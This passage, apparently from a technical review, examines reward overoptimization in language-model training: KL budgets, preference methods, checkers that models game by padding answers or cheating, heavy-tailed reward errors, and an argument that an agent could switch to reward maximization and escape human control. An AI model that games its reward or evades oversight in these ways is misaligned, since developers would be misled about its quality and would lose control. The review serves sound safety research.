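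Aouad and colleagues therefore advise setting the budget at roughly $\ln(pM)$. A budget that grows more slowly wastes data, and one that grows faster risks overoptimization. They also construct a dataset and a proxy by comparing every pair within a pool of about $\sqrt{2M}$ replies. As the data and the budget grow, the guaranteed gain from this construction comes within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the upper bound, even with noisy labels.

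The theory gives only a rough range for choosing a budget. In the example, the construction guarantees growing gains only up to $\ln(p\sqrt{2M})$, or 2.0 nats, so the useful budget lies between 2.0 and 8.7 nats. Nobody knows $p$ for a real system, and each factor of ten in $p$ changes the upper figure by about 2.3 nats. The theory also doesn't predict that true reward will decline as the budget grows. The proxy in the construction is the best possible estimate given the data, so expected true reward always equals expected proxy reward, and a larger budget never hurts on average. A decline requires a proxy that is a worse estimate than its data allow, as trained reward models apparently are.

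Aouad and colleagues used a public reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and sampled 600 replies to each, which gave 300 pairs per prompt. They varied the number of prompts to train proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Then they sampled 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at nominal budgets up to 8 nats.

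For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak. A curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, and a statistical test couldn't distinguish the two fits. A curve in $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3%, and a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. With the larger proxies and noise-free labels, the tests favored $\sqrt{\ln M}$. The fits were looser when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, and for the smallest proxy $\ln M$ then fit slightly better. Replacing best-of-n with an idealized version of KL-penalized reinforcement learning made little difference.

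The fits are good for such a crude model, especially since the gold scores were visibly skewed on all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined. But the experiment tests how the *height* of the peak grows with data. The number of samples at each peak came from the gold scores, so the results don't show that the rule for $K$ would have found the peak.

### Direct preference methods

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. The exact optimum under a KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so one can calculate an implied reward, $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, from the probabilities of the model and the reference. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model until the replies people preferred have higher implied rewards than the ones they rejected. The weight $\beta$ still controls how far the model moves from the reference.

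This does not remove overoptimization. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of $\beta$ and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. Models with loose KL budgets did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to decline almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. The formula for reinforcement learning fit these curves well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL, although a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well.

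Models relied on superficial features even under a tight KL budget. Rafailov and colleagues found that a reply's length alone predicted more of the implied reward at small budgets than at large ones. They suspect that a model with little room to change learns the simplest pattern in the preferences first. Longer summaries can be better, so this doesn't prove that the models were exploiting the proxy. But it weakens the idea that models improve in real quality over the first few nats and learn shortcuts only later. Correcting for length during training didn't remove the decline in quality.

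Two papers found the same humped curve and tried to change it. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the curve as common across these methods and varies $\beta$ from pair to pair, using a higher value where the preference label seems confusing. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports that at a weak setting, $\beta = 0.01$, every earlier method it tested still overoptimized except χPO, which adds a chi-squared penalty. The paper's own method reweights the training data, and its divergence levels off at about 30 nats, much as if training had stopped there. Of the settings tested for this method, the one with the highest win rate, about 92%, also had the highest KL.

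### Automatic checkers and weak penalties

Reinforcement learning with automatic checkers often has no KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) cites the training recipes for GLM-4.5 and OLMo, two families of open models, which omit the penalty for rule-based rewards. The penalty slows training and may not improve the result. Ackermann and colleagues consider leaving it out riskier when the checker is itself a language model. In one run, they trained a small model on grade-school math with a judge that could see the correct answers. The model still learned to produce answers that the judge wrongly rewarded, and its true score collapsed.

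In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), Yoon, Seo and colleagues kept a penalty but gave it a weight of only 0.001. Their checker tests whether a reply obeys constraints on its form, such as containing exactly five numbers, but not whether it answers the question. Even before any such training by Yoon and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro met the five-number constraint on one request with little more than the digits 0 to 4.

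Across five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, training on the checker raised constraint satisfaction from 27% to 45%, but answer quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.5 to 3.0. Users want answers that are good and also meet their constraints, so the drop in quality alone doesn't show that the trained models are worse overall. On three broader tests of instruction following, however, the models scored higher than they had before training in only 14 of 45 comparisons, so training appears to have been a net loss on most of what the tests measure.

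The penalty could hardly have prevented this. At a weight of 0.001, Moya and colleagues' bound guarantees only that a model starting at 27% acceptance stays within about 730 nats of the reference, provided the bound's assumptions hold. Yoon and colleagues used the reference model more successfully, to measure how probable each reply would be if the user had asked the question without the constraint. They added a bonus when that probability fell within a normal range. Quality stayed at 4.6, while constraint satisfaction rose to 35%. The range needed an upper limit because rewarding higher probability without one taught the models to repeat phrases.

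*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used a task where the true score of every output could be computed exactly. Models had to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request by citing the features that decided it. One flawed checker gave credit whenever the cited features were enough to determine the decision, with no penalty for citing extra ones. Training against this checker raised its score to 0.94 but lowered the true score from 0.73 to 0.67, because the models learned to cite unnecessary features, such as eight when only three mattered. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.87, a much larger change than the drop under the flawed checker.

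Two other flawed checkers in the same experiment, a language-model judge and a checker that confused related features, did no measurable harm. A third, which scored only the final decision, soon gave every answer full marks, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 training steps. The harm from padding recurred in all ten replication runs, but its size varied too much to predict. The outcome depended on whether the checker overrated something the model could easily do more of.

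### A cheap exploit and its mirror image

None of the checker results so far shows an exploit at a small divergence. An experiment by Moya and colleagues comes closer. They trained a half-billion-parameter model to replace digits according to given rules, using demonstrations that were 30% correct, 30% cheats and 40% failures. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

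If the starting model matched its demonstrations, this change requires only about 1.1 nats of divergence. Even half a nat would be enough to raise cheats from 30% to 78% of answers. These are minimums, and the real training run may have used more. Because the cheats were planted, the experiment doesn't show how often a model built on human text would have an exploit available that requires so little divergence.

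Moya and colleagues then repeated the training with a correction based on the true labels of the accepted answers they audited. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of the model's answers were correct, and when they audited a quarter of them, 95.2% were. Correct answers and cheats were equally common at the start, so making almost all answers correct takes the same minimum divergence from the starting model as making almost all of them cheats, about 1.1 nats.

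### KL as a stopping rule

On the Gao curves, stopping at a well-chosen KL works well, and the choice only has to be roughly right. The table, calculated from the two formulas, gives the share of the best possible gain that a policy keeps when it stops at various distances.

| KL at the stopping point | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the peak's | 75% | 85% |
| Half the peak's | 91% | 95% |
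| The peak's | 100% | 100% |
| Twice the peak's | 83% | 92% |
| Four times the peak's | 0% | 61% |

Stopping at half the ideal KL loses less than a tenth of the gain. Training to twice the ideal KL loses more, so stopping early is safer for a developer who is unsure. For a familiar combination of reward model, data and training method, a KL limit taken from previous runs is a sensible and easy safeguard.

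The KL at which quality peaks can change when the combination changes. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at a KL of $e^{2(\alpha/\beta - 1)}$, so raising $\alpha/\beta$ from 3 to 3.3 moves it from 55 to 99 nats. Larger changes in the proxy can easily move the peak by more than the factor of two that the table shows is tolerable. Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons also moves the peak. If each round behaves like the first, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that $k$ rounds multiply the best $d$ by $k$ and the best KL by $k^2$.

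The path to a given KL can also affect the model's quality. Ackermann and colleagues periodically replaced the reference with the current policy and resumed training. In theory, two such stages at KL weight $\beta$ have the same optimum as one stage at $\beta/2$, since each stage multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to normalization. In practice, training with resets reached a higher true reward than training in a single stage.

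Training statistics don't reliably locate the peak either. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between how accurately a model's implied rewards predicted human preferences and how good its summaries were. Ackermann and colleagues found that the gradient, which measures how strongly each training step pushes on the model's parameters, grew sharply as their model began to exploit the judge. In their experiments, penalizing large gradients prevented the collapse and worked better than a KL penalty. But their argument covers only exploits where a small change in the output causes a large jump in reward, and not all exploits work this way. For automatic checkers, Moya and colleagues' label-swapping proof also shows that cheats can't be detected from the training record alone, even if it includes KL measurements.

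Developers therefore have to measure the true objective at several distances, using human judgments or audits not used in training. This takes a lot of data near the peak, where the curve is flat. Reliably detecting a fall in win rate from 60% to 57% takes about 4,200 judgments at each of two checkpoints. A collapse like the one in Moya and colleagues' experiment would be detectable with a few dozen.

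## Heavy-tailed reward errors that cost almost no divergence

The exploit that needed the least divergence so far, in Moya and colleagues' digit-replacement experiment, took at least 1.1 nats because it had to appear in nearly all of the model's answers. An exploit with a high enough score can raise the average reward while staying rare. If one reply in 10,000 scores a million points, it adds 100 points to the average, and making a reply that common usually takes less than a hundredth of a nat. A KL budget limits how often a policy can produce such replies, but not how high they score. The danger therefore depends on how quickly replies become rarer under the reference policy as their scores rise.

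### Light and heavy tails

Let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability that the reference earns a reward above $t$. Kwa and colleagues call the distribution heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} e^{at}\,\bar F(t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0.$$

This means that $\bar F(t)$ eventually exceeds every exponential curve $e^{-at}$, however slowly that curve falls. A tail is light if some such curve, multiplied by a constant, stays above it. (A few irregular distributions meet neither condition.)

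Rewards that are Gaussian, exponential, or bounded above have light tails. Tails that fall like $1/t^2$ or $e^{-\sqrt{t}}$ are heavy, and so is the tail of a lognormal variable, whose logarithm is Gaussian. A heavy-tailed variable can still have finite variance, as the lognormal does.

### A gain of 200 for 0.0017 nats

Suppose the proxy reward is true utility plus an error, and under the reference the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ for every $t$ above 1. The average error is 2. About one output in a trillion has an error above one million, and those outputs have an average error of two million.

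Now take a policy that behaves exactly like the reference in 9,999 episodes out of 10,000. In the remaining episode, it draws from the outputs with errors above one million. The expected error rises by

$$0.0001 \times (2{,}000{,}000 - 2) \approx 200.$$

The two-bin formula gives the divergence, with the exploit's probability going from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-4}$:

$$0.0001 \ln(10^8) + 0.9999 \ln(0.9999) \approx 0.00184 - 0.00010 = 0.0017 \text{ nats}.$$

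If the error were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the entropy inequality would limit the rise at this divergence to 0.06.

The policy can earn a much higher proxy reward by using exploits further out in the tail. Throughout the table, it uses the exploit once in 10,000 episodes, and only the threshold changes.

| Error threshold | Rise in expected error | KL divergence (nats) | Largest rise for a unit Gaussian |
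|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 0.2 | 0.0004 | 0.03 |
| One million | 200 | 0.0017 | 0.06 |
| One billion | 200,000 | 0.0031 | 0.08 |
| One trillion | 200 million | 0.0045 | 0.09 |

Each thousandfold increase in the threshold multiplies the gain by a thousand and adds only 0.0014 nats.

This works because, with a heavy tail, the divergence needed per unit of reward falls toward zero as the outputs get more extreme. To raise the average by $M$ using outputs that score about $t$, a policy must produce them with probability $M/t$, which adds roughly $(M/t)\ln(1/\bar F(t))$ nats of divergence, or about $\ln(1/\bar F(t))/t$ nats per unit of reward. For a unit Gaussian this ratio is about $t/2$, so more extreme outputs require more divergence for the same gain. For an exponential tail $e^{-t}$ it stays at one. For the $1/t^2$ tail it is $2\ln t/t$, which falls toward zero. Kwa and colleagues'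 definition of a heavy tail is equivalent to this ratio falling to zero.

### What Kwa and colleagues proved

Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that for any heavy-tailed reference distribution with a finite mean, any target $M$ and any $\epsilon > 0$, some other distribution has a mean above $M$ and a KL divergence from the reference below $\epsilon$. Their proof scales up the probability of values above $t$ until it totals $c/t$, for a fixed $c$. As $t$ grows, the mean rises by at least $c$ while the divergence shrinks to zero.

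Applying this to a policy requires assuming that each action leads to one definite next state and that the reward depends only on the final state. Text generation satisfies both assumptions, since each action appends a token and the reward model scores the finished reply. A language model can therefore scale the probability of every complete reply by a factor that depends only on the reply's reward, and the right next-token probabilities follow from that. The theorem does not directly cover agents in environments that are themselves random. A trading program, for example, can't scale the probabilities of its episodes this way, because its policy has no control over how likely a favorable market is.

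If the reward is light-tailed under the reference distribution, any finite limit on KL divergence allows only a finite rise in expected reward, and the largest possible rise goes to zero as the limit does.

The same distinction matters for KL penalties. With a heavy tail, reward minus penalty has no maximum at any penalty weight $\beta$. An exponential tail is light, but it can cause this too. If the tail is $e^{-t}$ and $\beta$ is below 1, each extra unit of reward adds one nat of divergence, which increases the penalty by only $\beta$. A Gaussian tail gives a finite optimum at every positive $\beta$.

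A more favorable theorem covers errors that are light-tailed and independent of true utility. If true utility is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true utility grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. This is because the optimal policy multiplies each output's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. With $r$ equal to true utility $V$ plus error $X$, this factor splits into $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$. Because $V$ and $X$ are independent, $V$ has the same distribution as if training had used the true utility with the same $\beta$.

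In the earlier case, where quality and noise are Gaussian and equally variable, the error therefore only wastes divergence. If both have a standard deviation of 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, training raises the average of each by 2 and uses 4 nats. With a perfect proxy, the same rise in $V$ would have needed only 2 nats.

Kwa and colleagues also show that the problem extends beyond KL. They model optimization as keeping only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a rising threshold. If the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average true utility returns to the reference's level as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, average true utility grows without limit, provided true utility has no upper bound.

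They illustrated this with best-of-$n$ on synthetic numbers, for $n$ up to 65,536. In most cases the error had half the standard deviation of true utility, so the proxy looked good in ordinary use. With Gaussian errors, true utility kept rising. With lognormal or Student-t errors, which are heavy-tailed, it rose and then declined, and in five of six cases the decline began between about 100 and 1,000 samples. With an error so heavy-tailed that its variance was infinite, true utility never rose significantly above zero, the reference's level.

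### Worthless gains and harmful ones

A policy that departs from the reference in one episode out of 10,000 can't change ordinary outcomes much. In the example, average true utility changes by at most 0.0001 if true utility lies between 0 and 1, and by at most 0.06 if it is Gaussian-like with a standard deviation of 1. More generally, if both tails of true utility are light, the change in its average goes to zero with the divergence, because the theorem for light tails applies to true utility and to its negative.

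In the terms used earlier, this outcome is no gain rather than a net loss. Users get the reference's performance, while the designers see a proxy score that suggests enormous progress. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, make a similar distinction between a weak form of Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless for the true goal, and a strong form, where it is harmful.

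Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct a strong case in which large errors occur only where the true goal is nearly worthless. The goal is never negative and averages 1, and one version of their error has exactly the $1/t^2$ tail of the example. Among outputs with errors above one million, the goal averages about one trillionth. This dependence between error and goal is almost as bad as it can get, yet a policy that produces such outputs once in 10,000 episodes loses only 0.0001 of true utility. To lose nearly all its true utility, the policy would have to produce such outputs nearly always, which takes 27.6 nats of divergence.

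For a large loss to occur at a tiny divergence, the true objective must also have a heavy lower tail, or at least some enormous rare losses, and the outputs with extreme proxy rewards must be among those that cause such losses. If each output with an error above one million also did a million units of damage, the policy in the example would lose 100 units per episode. Kwa and colleagues' theorems do not imply that this is likely or unlikely.

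An error can also be huge because the proxy fails to penalize a disaster. If an output does a million units of damage and gets an ordinary proxy score, the error is a million, but training doesn't particularly favor that output. Policies that get very high proxy reward with almost no divergence exist only if the proxy reward itself has a heavy upper tail.

### Tests on two open reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia, and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The Pythia-based model's scores were close to Gaussian. Starling's were more spread out at the top than a Gaussian, but the plots did not clearly show whether the tail was heavy.

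Random tokens don't represent a real reference policy well, so they also sampled 16,000 short sequences from Llama 2 7B-chat and scored them with Starling. The scores were roughly Gaussian, with a longer tail on the low side. The Hill estimator, which estimates the exponent of a power-law tail from the largest values, never stabilized as it should for such a tail. A comparison with an exponential distribution also suggested a light tail.

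Sampling can't reveal an output that the reference produces once in a trillion tries. Kwa and colleagues therefore searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly, using an adversarial method developed to find text that breaks a chatbot's safety training. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of about −0.33, and its log-probability under Llama was −1,340. A policy that used this sequence in 1% of its replies would gain 0.026 points at a divergence of 13.35 nats. It would gain far more at the same divergence by always giving replies that score in the top 1 in 600,000.

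The highest-scoring outputs found were very improbable, and their scores were not very extreme, which is the opposite of the numerical example. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and Kwa and colleagues don't rule out that a better search would find higher scores.

They infer light-tailed errors from light-tailed rewards, arguing that heavy tails in error and in true utility would rarely cancel. Overlooked disasters are an exception, because the error is large precisely when true utility is low. So the tests are better evidence against proxy gains that need little divergence than against rare, severe mistakes.

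### Later measurements

Most studies from 2025 and 2026 found that reward models have light tails on ordinary text. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) sampled 5,000 completions from each of two partial solutions to a competition math problem and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model. The bulk of the scores was irregularly distributed, but the upper tail closely followed a Gaussian. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) models the scores for each prompt as a mixture of two Gaussians, which is also light-tailed, and gives evidence that the fit is reasonable.

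Some papers use "heavy tail" in another sense. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and call a tail heavy when many replies score near the maximum. They sampled 1,024 replies to each of 500 prompts and found that this kind of heaviness varied widely across prompts. Rewards limited to between 0 and 1 can't have a heavy tail in Kwa and colleagues' sense.

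Tail estimates are also easy to get wrong. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) estimated the *tail index* of toxicity scores for text from four language models. The index is zero for a tail that falls roughly exponentially, positive for a power law (0.5 for the $1/t^2$ tail) and negative for a tail with an upper limit. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009.

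Zhou also found indices of 0.9 to 1.2 for all four models, which would mean very heavy tails. The scores were probabilities between 0 and 1, so these values could not be right. When the scores were converted to log-odds, which are unbounded, the indices for the top 1% were between −0.18 and 0.

The top 5% of Kwa and colleagues' 16,000 Llama samples would determine the tail index to within about 0.035, according to Zhou's formula for the sampling error. That is precise enough to distinguish a light tail from a $1/t^2$ tail, at least over the range they sampled. But the heavy-tailed lognormal distribution also has a tail index of zero, so an index near zero doesn't by itself rule out exploits that require almost no divergence.

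None of these studies measured rewards for robots or for agents that act in the world. Many rewards for simulated bodies have an upper limit by design, including *DeepMimic*'s imitation reward and AMP's style reward, which both have a maximum of 1. A reward for raw speed has no limit, so a simulator fault that throws the body across the room could produce a very high reward. Kwa and colleagues expect heavy tails to be more of a problem in future rewards because many real-world quantities, such as financial returns, are heavy-tailed.

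### Bounded outputs and clipped rewards

A model with a limited reply length has finitely many possible replies, so the reward has a maximum and its tail is technically light. Kwa and colleagues answer that a reward is heavy-tailed in effect if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over that range. The numerical example supports this, since the policy's gain would fall only from 200 to 199 if no error could exceed 100 million.

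A low limit is much more effective. If the designers clip the error in the example at 10, so that anything higher counts as 10, the policy's gain falls from 200 to less than 0.001. By Pinsker's inequality, no policy with the same divergence could gain more than 0.27. In practice, designers can clip only the whole proxy reward, but the effect on a huge error is the same. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the catastrophic case.

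Many current rewards are already capped at low values. Automatic checkers usually give 0 or 1, and *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines its rewards between 0 and 1. Ziegler and colleagues' learned rewards, by contrast, had no fixed limit.

Clipping can misrepresent the true objective. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose designers clip its profits. The agent then has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one, or to pursue a rare, very large gain. Researchers routinely clip changes in Atari game scores to between −1 and 1, which can work well because the score was only a stand-in for good play.

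Clipping also leaves the proxy's ranking of outputs mostly intact. A worthless reply with an error of 10 still ranks above an excellent one that scores 5. Best-of-$n$ uses only this ranking, so a rescaling that preserves the order doesn't change its choices, even if it makes a heavy tail light. Clipping removes the huge rewards that make a rare exploit worthwhile at almost no divergence, but a policy allowed to diverge more can still make the exploit common.

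### Whether training would find such policies

Kwa and colleagues prove that these low-divergence policies exist, but do not claim that training usually finds them. They think it more likely that, with an ordinary KL penalty, reward and divergence would both grow without limit, and true utility might grow too.

They consider failure likely in two other setups. In one, the designers pass the average reward through a function with an upper limit before subtracting the penalty. Once the average nears that limit, the policy can improve its total mainly by reducing its divergence. A heavy tail lets it do so while keeping the reward high, and true utility returns to the reference policy's level.

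The other setup fixes a cap on KL divergence. The policy can use the divergence it is allowed to give better replies or to exploit errors more often. With a cap of half a nat, a Gaussian true utility can rise by at most one standard deviation. In the numerical example, if the policy used the same half nat on errors above one million, it could produce them in 2.2% of episodes and gain about 44,000 points. Training that maximizes the proxy would give up the better replies in favor of these errors.

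Training can reinforce an exploit only after the model has produced it, though. If an output occurs once in a trillion episodes, ten million episodes of training have only a one-in-100,000 chance of producing it. Training is much more likely to find an exploit that the model can reach through small steps that each earn more reward.

Kwa and colleagues built an exploit of that kind. They trained a one-billion-parameter language model on a proxy reward that added a heavy-tailed bonus, based on how often the word "the" appeared, to a reward model's score, which they treated as true utility. The training program adjusted the KL penalty to target 0.5 nats. At first the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later its replies consisted largely of "the", and the proxy reward passed one billion. Such replies are probably many nats from ordinary text, so the experiment shows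 a huge reward outweighing the KL penalty rather than an exploit at almost no divergence.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made an ordinary reward heavy-tailed by raising its absolute value to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking of replies. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters under a KL penalty and used a stronger reward model as the true objective. With the transformed rewards, the stronger reward model's score rose and then collapsed while the proxy reward kept rising. They saw no such collapse with the original reward.

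They then replaced KL with the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$,

$$D_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha}\right],$$

which for $\alpha = 2$ equals $\ln(1+\chi^2)$. It penalizes large probability ratios much more heavily. The policy in the numerical example has a KL divergence of 0.0017 nats but an order-2 Rényi divergence of 9.2. With orders from 2 to 10, the stronger model's score generally rose and leveled off. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a finite Rényi budget keeps the gain in reward finite for tails like $e^{-\sqrt{t}}$. Their bound doesn't shrink to zero with the budget, however, and it doesn't cover power laws such as $1/t^2$.

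In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues left the reward unchanged and trained a small model to attack Skywork-Reward-V2 by feeding it token sequences directly, without the prompt, so the sequences didn't have to be sensible text. With a KL penalty, the distribution of rewards developed a heavier upper tail as training went on, and a separate reward model's score of the outputs rose and then fell. A reward model that looks Gaussian on ordinary replies can therefore give extreme scores on other inputs. The attack has little bearing on policies that gain high reward with almost no divergence, though, because those depend on how often the reference model produces such sequences.

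Designers can also check the training records for outliers. If training reinforces an exploit because of its enormous reward, that reward should be easy to spot there. The exploit would be much harder to find by watching only the finished policy's behavior, since 9,999 episodes out of 10,000 look normal. Checking the records would fail if a model worked out how its reward is computed and first used an exploit after training, although this is much more speculative.

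### Errors that depend on quality

The reassuring theorem for light tails requires the error to be independent of true utility, and Kwa and colleagues accept that real errors probably aren't independent. Gao and colleagues found that true scores eventually fall as optimization continues, which could not happen if errors were light-tailed and independent. Since the open reward models appear to have light tails, Kwa and colleagues suspect that true scores fall because error depends on utility. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback succeeds.

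Conditions weaker than independence can sound sufficient and still fail. In Kwa and colleagues' counterexample, true utility is a standard Gaussian, and the proxy is correct on average at every level of true utility. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when true utility is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Almost all outputs with very high proxy reward then have true utility between −1 and 1, because a large error is far more likely than an equally large true utility. As proxy reward increases, average true utility approaches 1, because selection still favors the top of that range. Kwa and colleagues incorrectly give the limit as 0, but true utility stops growing in either case.

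Some dependence between the goal and the error is harmless. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that if the two are jointly Gaussian and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps growing as selection on the proxy gets stricter, whatever their correlation.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a math or coding problem with a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had more widely spread scores. When wrong answers have the wider spread and both sets of scores are Gaussian, best-of-$n$ improves at first and later gets worse, because the highest scores increasingly belong to wrong answers. In the limit it always picks a wrong answer, which is worse than picking an answer at random, even though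 neither distribution has a heavy tail.

The wrong answers catch up at roughly

$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right),$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation for correct answers, and $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ are those for wrong ones. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, this happens at about 260 samples, or 4.6 nats. Light tails do not prevent the harm, but here it takes thousands of times more divergence than the 0.0017 nats in the heavy-tailed example.

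The pattern also depends on which model wrote the answers. *Whether or Where?* (2026) tested 13 learned reward models on selecting answers to Python problems. When one of them, Eurus, chose among 32 answers, its success rate was 1.1 percentage points below its peak for answers from Llama 3 8B and 17.8 points below for answers from Claude 3 Haiku. The highest-scoring wrong answers were usually polished, so they would not have stood out as strange text.

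## Policies close to a model of humans but far from humans

A divergence budget measured from a network that imitates people doesn't limit how far the trained policy can be from the people. Cohen and colleagues show that a policy can match an imitator exactly and still have an infinite divergence from the people the imitator was trained to imitate. They also argue that an optimizer can exploit this gap most easily in situations the demonstrations never covered.

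### An action that people never take

The gap can appear even with only two possible outcomes. Suppose a human tutor never hangs up on a student, and an imitator trained on the tutor's calls gives hanging up a probability of 0.5%. The KL divergence of the tutor from the imitator is $-\ln 0.995$, or about 0.005 nats, so by this measure the imitation is excellent. A trained policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the tutor, because the policy sometimes hangs up and the tutor never does.

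KL can behave like this because, unlike ordinary distances, it doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Under that rule, two towns that are each within a mile of a third are at most two miles apart.

Training an imitator minimizes the divergence D(humans ‖ imitator), which barely increases when the imitator gives half a percent probability to something humans never do. The budget in reinforcement learning limits D(trained policy ‖ imitator), which compares the policy with the imitator, including the imitator's mistakes.

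An imitator that hangs up on one call in 200 does limited harm, even though its divergence from the tutor is infinite. The larger risk is that further training makes this mistake common, since a policy that always hangs up diverges from the imitator by only 5.3 nats.

### A one-time cost for maximizing reward

Cohen and colleagues analyze how much probability a *Bayesian imitator* would give to things people never do. This imitator keeps a large collection of programs that each predict what the demonstrators will do next. A program of $\ell$ bits starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter programs start with more weight. Programs that predict well gain weight, and the imitator's prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. When the collection contains every computable model, this method is called Solomonoff induction.

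The argument begins with a situation that has no precedent in the demonstrations. Programs whose predictions have all matched so far can predict different human actions here, and the data can't show which is right. A careful imitator therefore has to leave many possibilities open. It should be especially reluctant to rule out simple behavior, because short programs start with the most weight.

The argument also assumes that policies with nearly maximal reward can be simple in this sense, because a short program can search for the actions with the highest total reward even if the resulting behavior is intricate. An optimizer can then always follow this behavior, to which the imitator assigns a low but nonzero probability.

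The proof adds code to any program in the collection so that it predicts as before until an event $E$ happens and afterwards predicts that people will maximize the reward. If the added code takes $\Delta$ bits, the new program starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the old one. Both make the same predictions until $E$ happens, so data from before $E$ doesn't change the ratio of their weights.

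Doing this for every program shows that, when $E$ first happens, at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight belongs to programs that predict a switch to maximizing reward. The imitator therefore gives every later sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the reward-maximizing policy $\pi^*$ gives it. The log ratio can't exceed $\Delta\ln 2$, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \text{imitator}) \le \Delta \ln 2 \approx 0.69\,\Delta \text{ nats},$$

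however long the policy runs after the switch.

The added code has to describe the search, the reward, the event and a target value at which the search can stop. The target depends on the probability of the whole history, but it can be rounded to keep the code short. Even if that probability is one in $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, about 50 bits are enough to specify a target within 1% of the best achievable value.

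If all the added code took 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats. That is far more than anyone would allow for a single reply, so the theorem is little cause for concern about a chatbot limited to ten nats per answer. It matters more for long-running agents. At 0.04 nats per token, an agent's total allowance reaches 693 nats after about 17,000 tokens. The agent can also save the whole allowance by behaving exactly like the imitator until a suitable event occurs, and then use it all.

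The theorem concerns only the proxy reward, so the switch is harmful only if maximizing that reward is harmful. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that could permanently secure maximal reward only by escaping human control and setting the reward itself.

They also show that total variation would be a worse choice than KL. Under a cap on total variation, the best policy for the proxy raises the probability only of actions that maximize the reward, even when the reference imitates humans perfectly. With a perfect reference, a finite KL budget at least rules out actions humans never take.

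### Why more demonstrations barely help

More demonstrations affect the bound only by increasing the number of bits needed to describe the simplest unprecedented event, because more of the simple events have already happened. As an example, Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest unprecedented event in the second month of someone's life with the simplest one in the past month.

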